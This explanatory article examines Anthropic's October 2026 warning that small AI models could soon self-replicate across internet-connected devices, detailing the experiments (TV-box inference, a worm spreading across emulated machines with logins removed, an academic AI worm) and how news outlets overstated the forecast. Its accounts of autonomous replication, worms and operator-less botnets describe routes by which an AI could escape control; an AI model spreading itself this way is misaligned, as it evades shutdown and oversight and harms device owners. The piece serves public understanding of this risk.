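# Media and industry reactions to Anthropic's October 2026 warning about self-replicating AI on connected devices

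## What Anthropic tested and what it claimed

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, warned that small AI models may soon be able to copy themselves from one cheap internet-connected device to another without a human operating them. The warning appeared in a research post by the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for risky behaviour. Within two days, general, technology, security, insurance and cryptocurrency outlets had reported it, mostly as a story about "AI worms" or "AI botnets", and some people in the security and software industries had called it overblown. Much of the disagreement is about what the researchers did in the laboratory and how far their conclusions go beyond it.

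William Zhou and Daniel Freeman wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that small models "may be months away" from being capable enough to replicate on devices like smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. Such a replicator might spread slowly, but defenders would struggle to stop it, since switching off any one machine would leave the other copies running. The claim is based on several experiments, which differ a good deal in how much the model had to do and how much the researchers did for it.

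### Why small models

An AI language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anyone who has the file has the model. A model's size is usually measured by its number of weights, or parameters, so a "9B" model has nine billion of them. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. It requires enough memory to hold the weights and enough processing power to do the arithmetic in a tolerable time.

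A model's size determines where it can run. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some of the leading models supposedly have more than 5 trillion parameters. Models that large have to run in data centers, where their developers can monitor them and turn them off. Zhou and Freeman were concerned with "small" models, by which they meant those with 30 billion parameters or fewer. Many of these are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and no company controls where they run.

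The devices belong to the internet of things (IoT), a loose term for everyday objects with an internet connection, such as ovens, security cameras and TV boxes. Anthropic's researchers think those in homes and small businesses might be the first targets. These devices are always online and have historically had little security. *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a ‘Digital Slime Mold’* (Wright, 2026) quotes the post's claim that a growing number now ship with small chips designed to run AI models on the device.

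Well before October 2026, researchers were measuring the underlying worry, which they call autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA): a model deploying and spreading itself without human control. In RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025 that the UK's AI Security Institute hosts, Black, Stickland and colleagues divided replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of wherever its developer keeps them, installing a copy on other computers, and staying there for long periods. They tested five of that year's leading models on 86 tasks and found no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving fast. Getting the weights out hardly matters for an open-weight model, because anyone can download them. Zhou and Freeman point out that such a model could download its weights again from a public site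 as it spread, instead of carrying them along.

Zhou and Freeman break replication into the steps a single copy must complete, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). The model has to find a target machine, gain the ability to run programs on it, set up inference there, and go on to the next target. End-to-end replication means completing all of these steps with no help between them. Zhou and Freeman cite earlier work in which AI agents had already done this, scanning a network, breaking into a machine and copying model weights onto it. That work used a cluster of GPUs, the expensive processors that fill data centers. Zhou and Freeman wanted to know whether a replicator could manage without such hardware.

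### Fifteen TV boxes

The researchers first tested whether a useful model would run on cheap hardware. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes with 4 GB of memory each, for about $55 apiece, and networked them. They then ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters, on the networked boxes.

The model was too large for any single box because its 26 billion parameters, even when heavily compressed to half a byte each, take up 13 GB, more than the total memory of three boxes. The researchers therefore split the model into pieces and put one piece on each box. Each box passed its partial result to the next until the last one produced a token, the fragment of text (on average about three quarters of an English word) that a language model generates at each step. The process then repeated for the next token.

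The setup worked, at 0.39 tokens a second. The fifteen boxes together cost about $825, less than many laptops, and have 60 GB of memory, more than most laptops. But an answer of 1,000 tokens, or some 750 words, takes about 43 minutes. Installing software on an unfamiliar machine takes more than one answer, because the model has to try something, read the error message, and try again. If the whole job took 50,000 tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, the boxes would need about 36 hours to generate them. That is consistent with the research estimate of a day or more per copy, reported in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*.

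Gemma was also a favourable choice because it uses only about 4 billion of its parameters to produce each token, as the "A4B" in its name indicates. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would need much more arithmetic and run even slower on the same boxes.

*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small home experiment that gives a sense of what fits on one such device without splitting the model. Saxton put a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, a 768 MB file, on a cheap household computer with 4 GB of memory, gave it three rules and limited it to three named devices. The model followed the rules, but it also tried to turn on a garage light that was not among the three and does not exist. One evening with one model proves little, but it suggests why Anthropic's researchers joined fifteen boxes together.

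According to 华尔街见闻, people sliced and installed the model in the TV-box experiment. The experiment therefore shows that cheap hardware can host a fairly capable small model, but not that a model could get itself onto that hardware. The researchers tested that separately.

### Installing a model on strange hardware

Ordinary malicious software follows instructions that its author wrote in advance, and it tends to fail on a machine the author did not anticipate. Getting a language model to run is especially difficult because the right steps vary with the processor, the operating system, the amount of memory and the versions of installed software. Experienced programmers can lose hours to it. Zhou and Freeman think an AI replicator's main advantage over older malware would be its ability to work out unfamiliar devices for itself.

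Anthropic tested a 9B model on nine types of hardware, and it got inference running on eight. According to 华尔街见闻, the 9B model was Qwen3.5-9B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and it installed a different model of about the same size, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The hardware seems to have varied widely. The examples in that account include a small developer's board, a Mac, and a machine with a top-end gaming graphics card, and the last two are far more powerful than a TV box. The result is therefore good evidence that a small model can handle varied hardware, but weaker evidence about the cheapest devices.

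A second experiment tested whether the model could improve by learning from earlier failures. When one run of Qwen3.5-9B failed or got stuck, the researchers' software started a new one and gave it the previous run's notes, the error messages it had met and the approaches it had tried. They ran six generations this way. The first generation succeeded at the setup task 45% of the time, and later ones between 61% and 84%. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so the whole improvement came from the text passed between runs.

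Most likely, the 45% is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the eight out of nine is the number of hardware types on which a model succeeded at least once. A model can succeed on nearly every type and still fail more than half the time. The 45% matters more for a replicator, because each failed attempt takes hours on slow hardware.

This is the closest the research comes to the "adaptation" in ARA. It deserves to be taken seriously because a page of notes is tiny next to a file of weights, so a spreading model could easily bring it along. But the 84% that most readers will have seen comes from the best of the later generations, and the others range widely below it. The "generations" were also successive attempts in a laboratory, not copies that had spread, and the researchers' own software passed the notes from one attempt to the next.

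华尔街见闻 reports that the researchers also let Qwen3.5-9B consult Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger Anthropic model, whenever it ran into trouble, and that this did not help at all. The small model could not formulate useful questions. This is surprising, given how much the notes helped, and it is evidence against the idea that a weak model on a cheap device could make up for its weakness by getting help from a stronger one. It also fits Zhou and Freeman's diagnosis that small models already manage many of the single steps but go wrong when they have to combine them.

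### The simplified test

Most of the headlines came from the one experiment that put the steps together. The researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices, behind a firewall, and planted an AI worm on one of them. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone directing it. This worm's task was to find the other machines, copy itself to them, and set up a working AI model on each.

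GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and, according to 华尔街见闻, seven in the fifth. Smaller open-weight models could do individual steps but not the whole sequence. Nolan correctly reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the test to complete every step. Some reports call it the only model that succeeded, but Zhou and Freeman write of "GLM-5.2 and stronger models", and the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) uses the same wording. The stronger models were presumably proprietary.

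Taking over every machine requires high reliability on each one. If the count of eight includes the machine where the worm started, each trial called for seven successful copies, and five trials called for 35. GLM-5.2 made 34 of them, or 97%. If a model succeeds with any given machine 80% of the time, gets one attempt per machine, and the attempts are independent, its chance of taking all seven is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. At 45%, the rate of the small model without notes, the chance is below 0.5%. Real attempts are not independent and a worm can retry, so these figures are not predictions, but they show why a model that is fairly good at taking a single machine can have little chance of taking all seven, and why a modest gain in reliability could change the result abruptly.

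Four successes in five trials show that GLM-5.2 can do this, but five trials are too few to show how reliably. The results are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

According to 华尔街见闻, the model GLM-5.2 installed on each machine was again Llama 3.1 8B, not a copy of GLM-5.2 itself. GLM-5.2 has hundreds of billions of parameters and would not fit on anything like a TV box. The test therefore showed a large model spreading a small one. Full self-replication would require a model small enough to fit on these devices and capable enough to do what GLM-5.2 did, which is why so much in the post depends on how quickly small models improve.

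The most important limitation, which Anthropic itself stated, is that the researchers made breaking in trivial: the target machines asked for no password or login. They wrote that the results therefore give "an upper bound on real-world success", meaning that the same model should do no better on real devices, and probably worse. How much worse depends on the devices. For example, a model that could get into one in ten of the machines it found, and then completed the rest of the job 97% of the time, would succeed on just under 10% of machines. A worm could still spread at that rate, because it can try a great many machines on the open internet and does not need all of them, but it would be far from clearing a network in four trials out of five.

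Anthropic had some reason to skip the break-in. 华尔街见闻 notes that existing security benchmarks already measure how well AI systems find targets and get into them, and that setting up inference on an unknown machine was the step that had been blocking automated programs. Testing the less studied step on its own is good science, but the score does not measure the odds of the complete attack. Critics emphasized this limit in the days after publication.

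### One network or two

Press accounts of the network experiments do not match. Nolan describes a single network of eight machines, while Wright describes two networks of eight nodes each, with a more difficult "pivot node" as the gateway from one to the other.

Anthropic most likely ran two different tests, which would reconcile Wright's and Saxton's accounts. According to Wright, the researchers handled both the break-in and the inference setup in the two-network test. In the single-network test, GLM-5.2 had to set up a working model on every machine, and only the break-in was easy. Wright also mentions "another test" with a trivial break-in and an upper-bound caveat, but doesn't describe it further. Saxton attaches the same caveat to the test with eight emulated devices, in which four of five attempts succeeded completely.

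On that reading, the two-network test measured only whether a model can find its way through a divided network once the other problems have been solved for it. Wright gives no scores for that test. The four-in-five result comes from the single network, so it does not show that GLM-5.2 took over sixteen machines and a gateway.

### From the results to the forecast

The post's opening summary moves from test results to a warning in three claims, each weaker than the one before. The first is that GLM-5.2 and stronger models "are capable of end to end replication" in the simplified evaluations. The second is that small models will match that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The third is that small replicators that run on their own weights "may be possible soon after".

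The first reports a result, within the limits already described. Anthropic's other results concern the TV boxes, the eight hardware types and the effect of the notes.

The second is an extrapolation. The researchers tracked how quickly small open-weight models had improved and extended the trend, which reaches GLM-5.2's level less than twelve weeks after the post appeared. The method is reasonable, since small models have repeatedly caught up with larger ones from a year or so earlier, and a trend line is a better guide than a hunch. But the forecast covers only performance on the test. If the forecast comes true on schedule, a small model will be able to pass a test on unsecured devices by the end of 2026. Several news stories left out this condition, the "if", or both.

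The third sentence is conjecture, and Zhou and Freeman mark it as such with "may". No experiment in the post combined everything that separates a small model passing the simplified test from one spreading through people's homes. People installed the model on the real TV boxes, and the eight machines that the worm took over were emulations running in the cloud. A real replicator would have to break into devices that somebody had at least tried to secure, reason at a fraction of a token per second, and spread faster than owners unplugged it. It would also need the ability to last, one of the four abilities that Black and colleagues listed. Reaching a machine in a short trial does not demonstrate that ability.

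Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", a line Saxton quotes. They gave other reasons to temper the warning. Any such replicator would spread slowly, with the number of infected devices taking days to double, and even a very large network of hijacked boxes would have little computing power by data-center standards. It would also be conspicuous, because TV boxes do not normally send files as large as a model to other people's TV boxes. At half a byte per parameter, an 8B model is a file of about 4 GB and a 26B model one of 13 GB. Stanciuc reports the researchers' view that internet providers could detect this traffic and quarantine the customers it comes from.

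These caveats concern when a replicator might appear and how much harm it could do. Zhou and Freeman hedge much less about whether one will appear at all. Wright reads the post as treating self-replicating AI as inevitable. The post's closing advice, which supports that reading, is to harden systems so that replicators have difficulty spreading, and also to prepare for a world in which "they are here to stay".

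## How headlines reported the "months away" forecast

Editors had about a dozen words to convey a forecast full of conditions. Zhou and Freeman wrote that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, "they'll match this capability level by the end of this year", referring to GLM-5.2's level on the simplified test. They gave no date for actual replicators, writing only that these "may be possible soon after".

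In the post's opening sentence, the researchers wrote that small models "may be months away from being capable enough to self-replicate" on commercial devices, without mentioning the pace or the test. Anthropic's summary for search engines and social media used stronger wording, "only months away". A journalist who read no further could leave out both conditions and still accurately report what Anthropic had said.

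### The first two days

Anthropic published the post at 19:30 UTC on Monday, 12 October. Reuters published a short story within ten hours, and Stanciuc's report for The Next Web, a technology site, appeared soon afterwards. Just before noon UTC on 13 October, SecurityWeek, a security trade site, published *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026). ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) came out a minute later, and Euronews' *Anthropic warns AI will soon self-replicate and spread beyond data centres* (2026) followed that afternoon.

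Some writers tailored the story to their readers. *Apple launches hub as Anthropic issues connected home AI risk warning* (Sellers, 2026), in Insurance Business, tied it to a product launch. *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (Bolt, 2026), on the conservative site Townhall, was hostile, and its summary calls the claims "exaggerated and premature". *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Across Smart-Home Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Satter, 2026), a longer news story, ran in Insurance Journal on 14 October. The technology site Engadget published a feature at the end of the month, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026), which told readers that the threat is "less novel than it seems".

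| Outlet | Report | Published (UTC unless noted) | Wording of the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSL and others | Reuters | 13 October, 05:14 | "may soon self-replicate" |
| The Next Web | Stanciuc | 13 October, 06:55 | "may soon copy themselves" |
| SecurityWeek | Kovacs | 13 October, 11:58 | "could soon self-replicate" |
| ABC News | ABC News | 13 October, 11:59 | "could soon copy themselves" |
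| Euronews | Euronews | 13 October, 14:01 | "will soon self-replicate and spread" |
| Insurance Business | Sellers | 13 October, 16:18 | "risk warning", with no forecast |
| Townhall | Bolt | 13 October, 2:45 pm local time | "may soon replicate", then "There's just one problem" |
| Fortune | Nolan | 13 October | "could soon copy themselves" |
| Insurance Journal | Satter | 14 October, 05:14 | "may soon self-replicate" |
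| Engadget | Bonifacic | 31 October, 12:30 | a question: "What happens when" |

Critics were slow to appear in the most widely distributed versions. Neither the Reuters story nor ABC's quotes anyone outside Anthropic.

### One Reuters story under many names

Reuters syndicates its stories, selling them to other outlets that publish them on their own sites, often with the agency's headline. This makes coverage look broader than it is. Gargi Gupta, a Reuters reporter in Bengaluru, wrote the story, which consists of an opening sentence and eight bullet points, all paraphrasing the post. KSL in Utah, the Deccan Chronicle in India, the Express Tribune in Pakistan and an American radio station, 93.3 The Drive, all ran it under the same headline.

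The radio station KSL probably took the story from an automatic feed, since it posted the story at 05:14 UTC, the same minute as the time stamp in the file name of the accompanying Reuters photograph. Nobody at any of these outlets needed to open Anthropic's post. The four headlines therefore reflect one reporter's reading of it, and any mistake in that reading would appear in all four.

The outlets differed more in the line they ran under the headline. The Deccan Chronicle used Gupta's sentence about the simplified tests, "where some security steps were removed", so its readers saw the main caveat immediately. The Express Tribune wrote that models with under 30 billion parameters "could replicate, but struggled to complete the entire process". This makes no sense, because replicating means completing the process.

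The confusion can be traced through changes in wording. Zhou and Freeman wrote that small models can complete "many of the individual steps". Gupta wrote that they could complete "the many steps needed for replication", which implied that they could complete all of them. Her next bullet point mostly corrected this by adding that the models struggled with the whole sequence. Someone at the Express Tribune then seems to have combined the two bullet points into one line that described the models as replicating.

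ABC News published its story under Jon Haworth's byline and did not credit Reuters for the text. Haworth quoted the post directly, but several of his other sentences match Gupta's almost word for word, including one about systems that would "replicate slowly and rely on widely available, relatively insecure computing resources". Those sentences also contain stray invisible formatting characters like those found throughout the Reuters text on KSL's site. ABC most likely combined the wire story with quotations from Anthropic.

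Satter's article is probably Reuters copy too. Satter has covered cybersecurity for Reuters for years, and the sentence about GLM-5.2 and the removed security steps is identical to Gupta's, though a shared sentence is weaker evidence than a credit line. The article is a separate, fuller story, with reporting that Gupta's lacks, such as the background to an earlier warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If it did come from Reuters, Reuters reporters wrote all or part of what at least six outlets published.

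None of this makes the coverage wrong, but the number of headlines is not evidence for the forecast, because even the reporters who worked independently were mostly describing the same post. Only outsiders who had tested something themselves or who knew the devices well could add evidence.

### "May", "could" and "will"

The headlines did fairly well if judged only by their verbs. Nearly all the headlines that made a prediction used "may soon" or "could soon", and few readers would distinguish between the two. Even Bolt, who thought the claims were exaggerated, described them with "may soon".

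"May" is a weak hedge because readers learn from it only that the event might not happen, not what it depends on. Readers told only that AI "may soon" copy itself would not know that the forecast assumes a steady pace of improvement, so they would not know to watch whether small models keep improving.

Some coverage also dropped the qualification that the forecast was about ability. Zhou and Freeman wrote about models being "capable enough" to replicate, which concerns what a model could do if somebody set it going. Gupta and ABC kept those words. The summary of Nolan's story in Fortune describes models that "may be months away from spreading across gadgets", and Satter wrote that they "could be months away from self-replicating". Both phrases describe an event rather than an ability, but a capable model still needs someone to release it, or some way of getting loose, before anything spreads.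 Kovacs's headline may have changed in the same way during editing. The published headline has "could soon self-replicate", whereas the article's web address still has "may soon be able to self-replicate", most likely from an earlier version.

Euronews went furthest, with "will soon". Zhou and Freeman's post also uses "will", in "they'll match this capability level", but that prediction comes after an "if" and applies to a test. The Euronews headline omits both, which changes the claim.

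Hypothetical numbers show how much the Euronews headline differs from Anthropic's forecast. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that small models keep up their historical pace, and a 40% chance that a small model that passes the test could spread across real devices within a few months. The chance of both is 32%, so that reader can accept everything in Anthropic's forecast and should still consider the headline more likely false than true.

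Under the unhedged headline, the same Euronews page has a summary much closer to the original, in which models "may be mere months away from being able to" copy themselves. Far more people see headlines than read the text under them. The summary also adds a condition, describing the models as difficult to stop "should they decide to carry out cyberattacks". In the post's opening summary, they are difficult to stop because there is no central point to shut off, regardless of what the models decide, if anything.

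Euronews publishes in many languages, so its headline appeared in many places, much as Gupta's did through syndication. The French and Spanish versions also say AI "will soon" replicate, and the Portuguese version says it is "about to". The German version is milder, saying AI "can soon" spread by itself.

### What happened to the end-of-year date

The date was the most concrete part of the forecast and the easiest to misreport, because it applied only to the test. Stanciuc reported it correctly. She described a simplified test "where the hacking step was made easy", then wrote that small models could reach "this level" by the end of the year if they kept improving at their current pace. The subheading above her article, "self-spreading AI could arrive this year", leaves out both the test and the condition about pace. It also moves the arrival of self-replicating AI from some time after the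 end of the year to before it.

In her Reuters version, Gupta kept the condition about pace but did not connect the date to the simplified tests, which she had mentioned three bullet points earlier. She wrote that small models improving at their historical rate "would be able to autonomously replicate by the end of this year". She then added "with small weight-based replicators following suit soon after", turning the original "may be possible" into a prediction that it would happen.

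Her sentence is also confusing. In the post, passing a test with the doors open comes before spreading among devices in the world. She describes the first stage as small models replicating autonomously by December, so it isn't clear what is left for the small replicators to do "soon after".

ABC's version has the same ending and omits the condition about pace. Haworth wrote that small models "might be able to autonomously replicate by the end of this year". The "might" is weaker than Gupta's "would" and may be there to make up for the missing "if", but it is a poor substitute. ABC's story does not mention GLM-5.2 or the simplified test, so readers could not tell from it that the date referred to a laboratory score.

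Lack of space doesn't fully explain these losses. Ten days after the research appeared, Saxton summarized it on a personal blog, covering the TV boxes, the result for GLM-5.2 and why that result was an upper bound in one paragraph. It was an upper bound because the researchers had left the devices' debug port, a connection meant for developers, without authentication. Saxton saved space partly by omitting the end-of-year date, which a news editor would have been unlikely to cut because it made Anthropic's post newsworthy.

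### The Chinese model

ZeroHedge, a financial blog, said in its headline that a Chinese model had "pulled it off". The model, GLM-5.2, is Chinese and did complete the simplified test. But the headline makes a forecast about small models sound like something a large model had already done, and few readers would have guessed that "it" was a test with the login removed.

The models' nationality is also a distraction, because stronger models could do the task too, so being Chinese did not set the successful ones apart. GLM-5.2 matters because its weights are open, as are those of Gemma and Llama, the American models in the research. The Chinese site Wallstreetcn made Anthropic the subject of its headline, which translates roughly as "the Claude team is stirring things up again".

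Chinese open-weight models are a legitimate subject for coverage, because rules that bind only American companies would do little about a replicator built on weights that a Chinese company had published. But a reader would struggle to learn from the phrase "pulled it off" that the issue is who can restrict open models.

### What would settle the forecast

The forecast's date is 31 December 2026. To check it, someone would have to run a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer on the simplified test and see whether it does about as well as GLM-5.2. A pass would confirm only the dated part of the forecast.

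Readers who had the forecast from Reuters or ABC would expect small models to be replicating autonomously by New Year, or at least able to. If no outbreak had occurred by then, they might conclude that Anthropic had been wrong, even though Zhou and Freeman never predicted one by that date. If a small model passes the test in December, a headline writer could truthfully report that Anthropic's prediction had come true, and readers who remember "will soon self-replicate" would wrongly think that AI was spreading through devices like their televisions.

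The forecast's original wording makes it hard to prove wrong. The researchers got their date by extending a trend line, on the condition that the trend continues. If small models fall short at the end of December, the natural explanation will be that they did not improve at their historical rate, so the condition was not met and the forecast was not strictly wrong. Readers needed some idea of how likely the trend was to hold, but Zhou and Freeman's summary gives no probability for that. Journalists who dropped the condition reported the post less faithfully, but they also turned the forecast into a prediction that could fail.

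## The "worm" description and other biological comparisons

Most reporters called the self-replicating AI in Anthropic's warning a "worm", a standard term in computer security that Zhou and Freeman had also used. Some also compared it to other organisms, and one outlet wrote that models might "decide" to attack.

### Worms, viruses and copied weights

Zhou and Freeman define a worm as software that "copies itself from one computer to the next without human input". A computer virus also copies itself, but it needs a host file, such as a document or another program, and usually a person to open it. Many people use the two words interchangeably, and some malicious software has spread both ways. The difference matters to device owners because avoiding strange email attachments does not stop a worm that gets in through an unprotected connection.

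A worm need not involve AI. WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, followed fixed instructions. A model that copies its own weights is not necessarily a worm either, although stories about self-copying AI, such as Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* on tests by Palisade Research, can give that impression. Copied weights do nothing until something runs them, and a model could copy itself to a server it had rented, without breaking into anything. To behave like a worm, the copy has to start running on the new machine and then spread to the next.

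Zhou and Freeman's "AI worm" combines the two. It would carry its weights with it, or download them again, and run inference on the machines it had taken over. The weights would be part of the malware's payload, the portion of a malicious program that does its work. The worm would not need an account with an AI company, so no company could stop it by closing one. It could also work out how to deal with devices its author had not planned for.

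Researchers also use "worm" for malicious instructions that spread through the files AI agents read, as in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026). Only the text spreads, not model weights, because each agent already has a model. By the traditional definitions this is arguably closer to a virus, since the instructions sit in a file and need something to read them. Anyone who looks up "AI worm" after reading the October coverage may find defenses against these instructions rather than against self-replicating AI.

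### The worm that academics had already built

In the earlier study that Zhou and Freeman cite, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a working worm around an open-weight language model. The researchers are from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow.

The "AI-powered worm" that Wright recalled in Gizmodo almost certainly comes from this same study. Wright described a team of academics, a model the team did not name, and a network of Linux, Windows and IoT devices, all of which match the study.

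Guan and colleagues released their worm on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common security flaws. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. On average, the worm took control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20 of them, about 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

An ordinary worm exploits a fixed list of flaws, so people can stop it by patching them. This worm instead examined each machine and devised an attack for it. In the experiments, it even used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended.

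Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark covered the study in the newsletter *Import AI 467* two months before the company's warning. Clark (2026) gives success rates of about 80% for finding a flaw, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for installing a copy, which multiply to about 37% for a complete attack. The worm still reached well over a third of the network, probably because new copies retried machines that earlier ones had failed to infect.

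"AI worm" was therefore a realistic term by October, but this worm needed much better hardware than a smart oven. According to Clark, its model fit on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory, while Anthropic's fifteen TV boxes had only 60 GB combined. The worm spread to IoT devices, but its copies there could not run the model, so they sent their queries to machines with GPUs that the worm had already taken over. In their summary of the study, Zhou and Freeman describe the worm as copying weights "across a GPU cluster", which omits the weaker devices but correctly identifies the hardware it depended on.

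The two experiments also made different steps easy. Guan and colleagues required their worm to break in through flaws they had planted, but gave it ready-made tools for installing copies. In Anthropic's simplified test, the break-in was trivial, but the model had to do the installing. The combined results don't show that AI can now carry out the whole process, because they came from different models on different machines. Neither experiment had a small model do both jobs from a cheap device.

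Anthropic's test worm also fell short of Anthropic's own description of an AI worm. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the researchers kept the model controlling the worm on a separate server because it would not fit on the emulated devices. The program spread from machine to machine, so "worm" is a fair name for it, but the researchers could have stopped it by switching off that server. According to the warning, a real replicator would have no such central point. The academic worm came closer because its model ran on the machines it had captured.

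### Who used which image

Zhou and Freeman mostly use the word "replicator" in the opening of their post. They introduce "AI worm", in quotation marks, after defining an ordinary computer worm. "AI worm" was much more prominent in the coverage.

CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026) put "AI worms" in quotation marks and hedged the claim with "may". Its first sentence describes the worms as about to "infest" homes, and its second describes models that could "clone themselves". Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news site, also used "AI worms" in its headline and added "like a virus". Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices*, dropped the hedge from the headline, although the summary on the same Futurism page says only that such worms "may be just months away".

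Trade and technology sites also used the word "worm". Kovacs, writing for security professionals, used the phrase "AI worms built on small models" in the summary of the SecurityWeek article. Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026) reposted an Ars Technica report about "self-replicating malware" under one of the site's usual joke headings, "AI-worm dept."

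Nolan was one of the few to explain the term "worm", defining it as a malicious program that copies itself between computers "on its own". Fortune illustrated the article with a digital snake coming out of a laptop.

The most unusual comparison appeared in Gizmodo, where Wright reported that Anthropic's post described a fully autonomous system as a "digital slime mold". Wright added that Anthropic had not created such a system and that the experiments were lax about security. But the article also calls the hypothetical system a "self-replicating AI virus". Neither "slime mold" nor "virus" appears in the opening summary of Anthropic's post.

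ABC News wrote in its headline that models "could soon copy themselves", without comparing them to an organism. This describes the forecast more plainly than "worm" does.

### Speed and infection

Anthropic's researchers expect self-replicating AI to spread far more slowly than "worm" implies to readers who remember WannaCry, which reached hundreds of thousands of systems within days. They expect the number of infected devices to take days to double. If it doubled every two days, a replicator that started on one device would be on about 11 after a week. Nolan corrected the impression of speed by reporting the slow growth, which the headlines about worms left out.

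The slime mold comparison conveys speed better. Slime molds creep slowly towards food, have no brain, and can survive being cut into pieces, much as a replicator with no central point could survive the loss of some devices. The comparison is weaker on resistance, because Wright's slime mold is "colonizing a petri dish", where nothing resists it. That reasonably describes a test on machines with no login, but not the internet, where many devices have at least some protection.

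"Virus" is wrong in the computing sense, since Anthropic describes neither a host file nor a user who has to open one, but it works better as a biological comparison. A biological virus is inert until it uses a cell's machinery to make copies, and model weights are inert until a computer runs them. Anthropic co-founder Clark blurred the terms before most journalists did, calling the academic worm a "virus" and describing it as "persistent" and "self-sufficient". He also suggested that people might need to release defensive AI agents as "white blood cells".

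The snake comparison fits worst because a snake is a single animal with a head, and a replicator without a central point would have nothing equivalent to cut off.

"Infect" is security jargon for getting malicious software onto a machine, but it can make readers think an outbreak is under way or inevitable. CBS avoided this by writing in its headline that worms "may soon be able" to infect devices. In Landymore's headline, the worms "will" infect "your" devices, which Anthropic never predicted. No worm in the research infected a household device, and it was especially important for stories about AI worms to say so.

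### Whether the models "decide"

Of the outlets, Euronews most clearly attributes intent to the models. Its story appears on social media as *Anthropic warns AI models will soon self-replicate on their own* (2026), with a summary in which Euronews says the models would be difficult to stop "should they decide to carry out cyberattacks".

This description gets the order of events wrong by having models first spread through people's ovens and televisions and then say they might later choose to attack something. Spreading to a device without permission is already a cyberattack, even if the model does nothing except copy itself.

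The word "decide" also goes beyond the evidence. Nolan reports that in the simplified test, the worm "was tasked with" finding the other machines and copying itself to them. In criticizing the research, Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, similarly noted that the researchers' software had launched the programs with explicit instructions to spread. The Dispute Index summarizes one of his conclusions as "no agency".

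Kurtzer is right that the experiment gives no evidence that a model would spread without being told to. But "no agency" is too strong if it means that the model made no choices, because it had to choose commands, interpret errors and try something else when an installation failed. Anthropic tested these decisions about how to carry out a task. It did not test whether a model would decide to attack in the first place, which is what the Euronews summary is about.

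The warning doesn't depend on that second kind of decision. WannaCry did enormous damage with no goals of its own, and a person who released an AI worm could give it a goal in one sentence. Readers who find it far-fetched that a television would attack its owner might dismiss the Euronews version, and with it a risk that requires only a capable model and a malicious person. Others might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had found models that wanted to attack.

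Milder wording can have a similar effect. The researchers' software collected notes from small models and passed them to the next run, but Nolan wrote that the models "left notes for later copies of themselves", which sounds like planning for one's descendants. The phrase "on their own" in the Euronews title is similarly ambiguous. It can mean "without help" or "on their own initiative", and Anthropic was trying to measure only the first.

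Anthropic's researchers contributed to the confusion by using the term "rogue replicator". Their definition of autonomous replication requires only that a model spread without human control, so a worm that somebody deliberately built and released would qualify. "Rogue" suggests disobedience, but every model that completed the simplified test was following the researchers' instructions.

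## The "botnet" description and how fast one could grow

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices, normally run by a person or group. In Insurance Journal, Satter described botnets as "vast networks of devices controlled by malicious operators", who use them to send spam, plant malware and swamp targets with bogus traffic. The rogue replicator that Zhou and Freeman describe would have no operator. A person might release it, but the model would then pick its own targets, and nobody could order it to stop.

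The difference matters most to whoever has to shut the network down. A botnet's operator needs some way to reach the hijacked devices, so police can seize the servers that carry the commands, or arrest the operator. DoNews' Chinese explainer *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026) gives a recent example. On 19 March 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had acted with Germany and Canada against four botnets, which together had infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, digital video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. Their operators sold access to other criminals. Investigators can follow the payments and messages such sales leave behind, but a replicator would have no customers and so would not leave that trail.

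Like self-replicating AI, some human-run botnets have no main server to seize, because they relay commands from device to device. But they still have an operator, who can make mistakes or go to prison.

A botnet can also be a worm, since "worm" describes how a program spreads and "botnet" describes who controls the infected devices. Mirai, which appeared ten years ago, was both. DoNews recounts how it searched the internet for devices and tried common factory-set usernames and passwords. An early version captured large numbers of cameras and routers with only 64 combinations. Automatic spread is therefore not new, but Anthropic's warning adds that the AI would have no operator and could figure out unfamiliar devices.

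### Who each report put in charge

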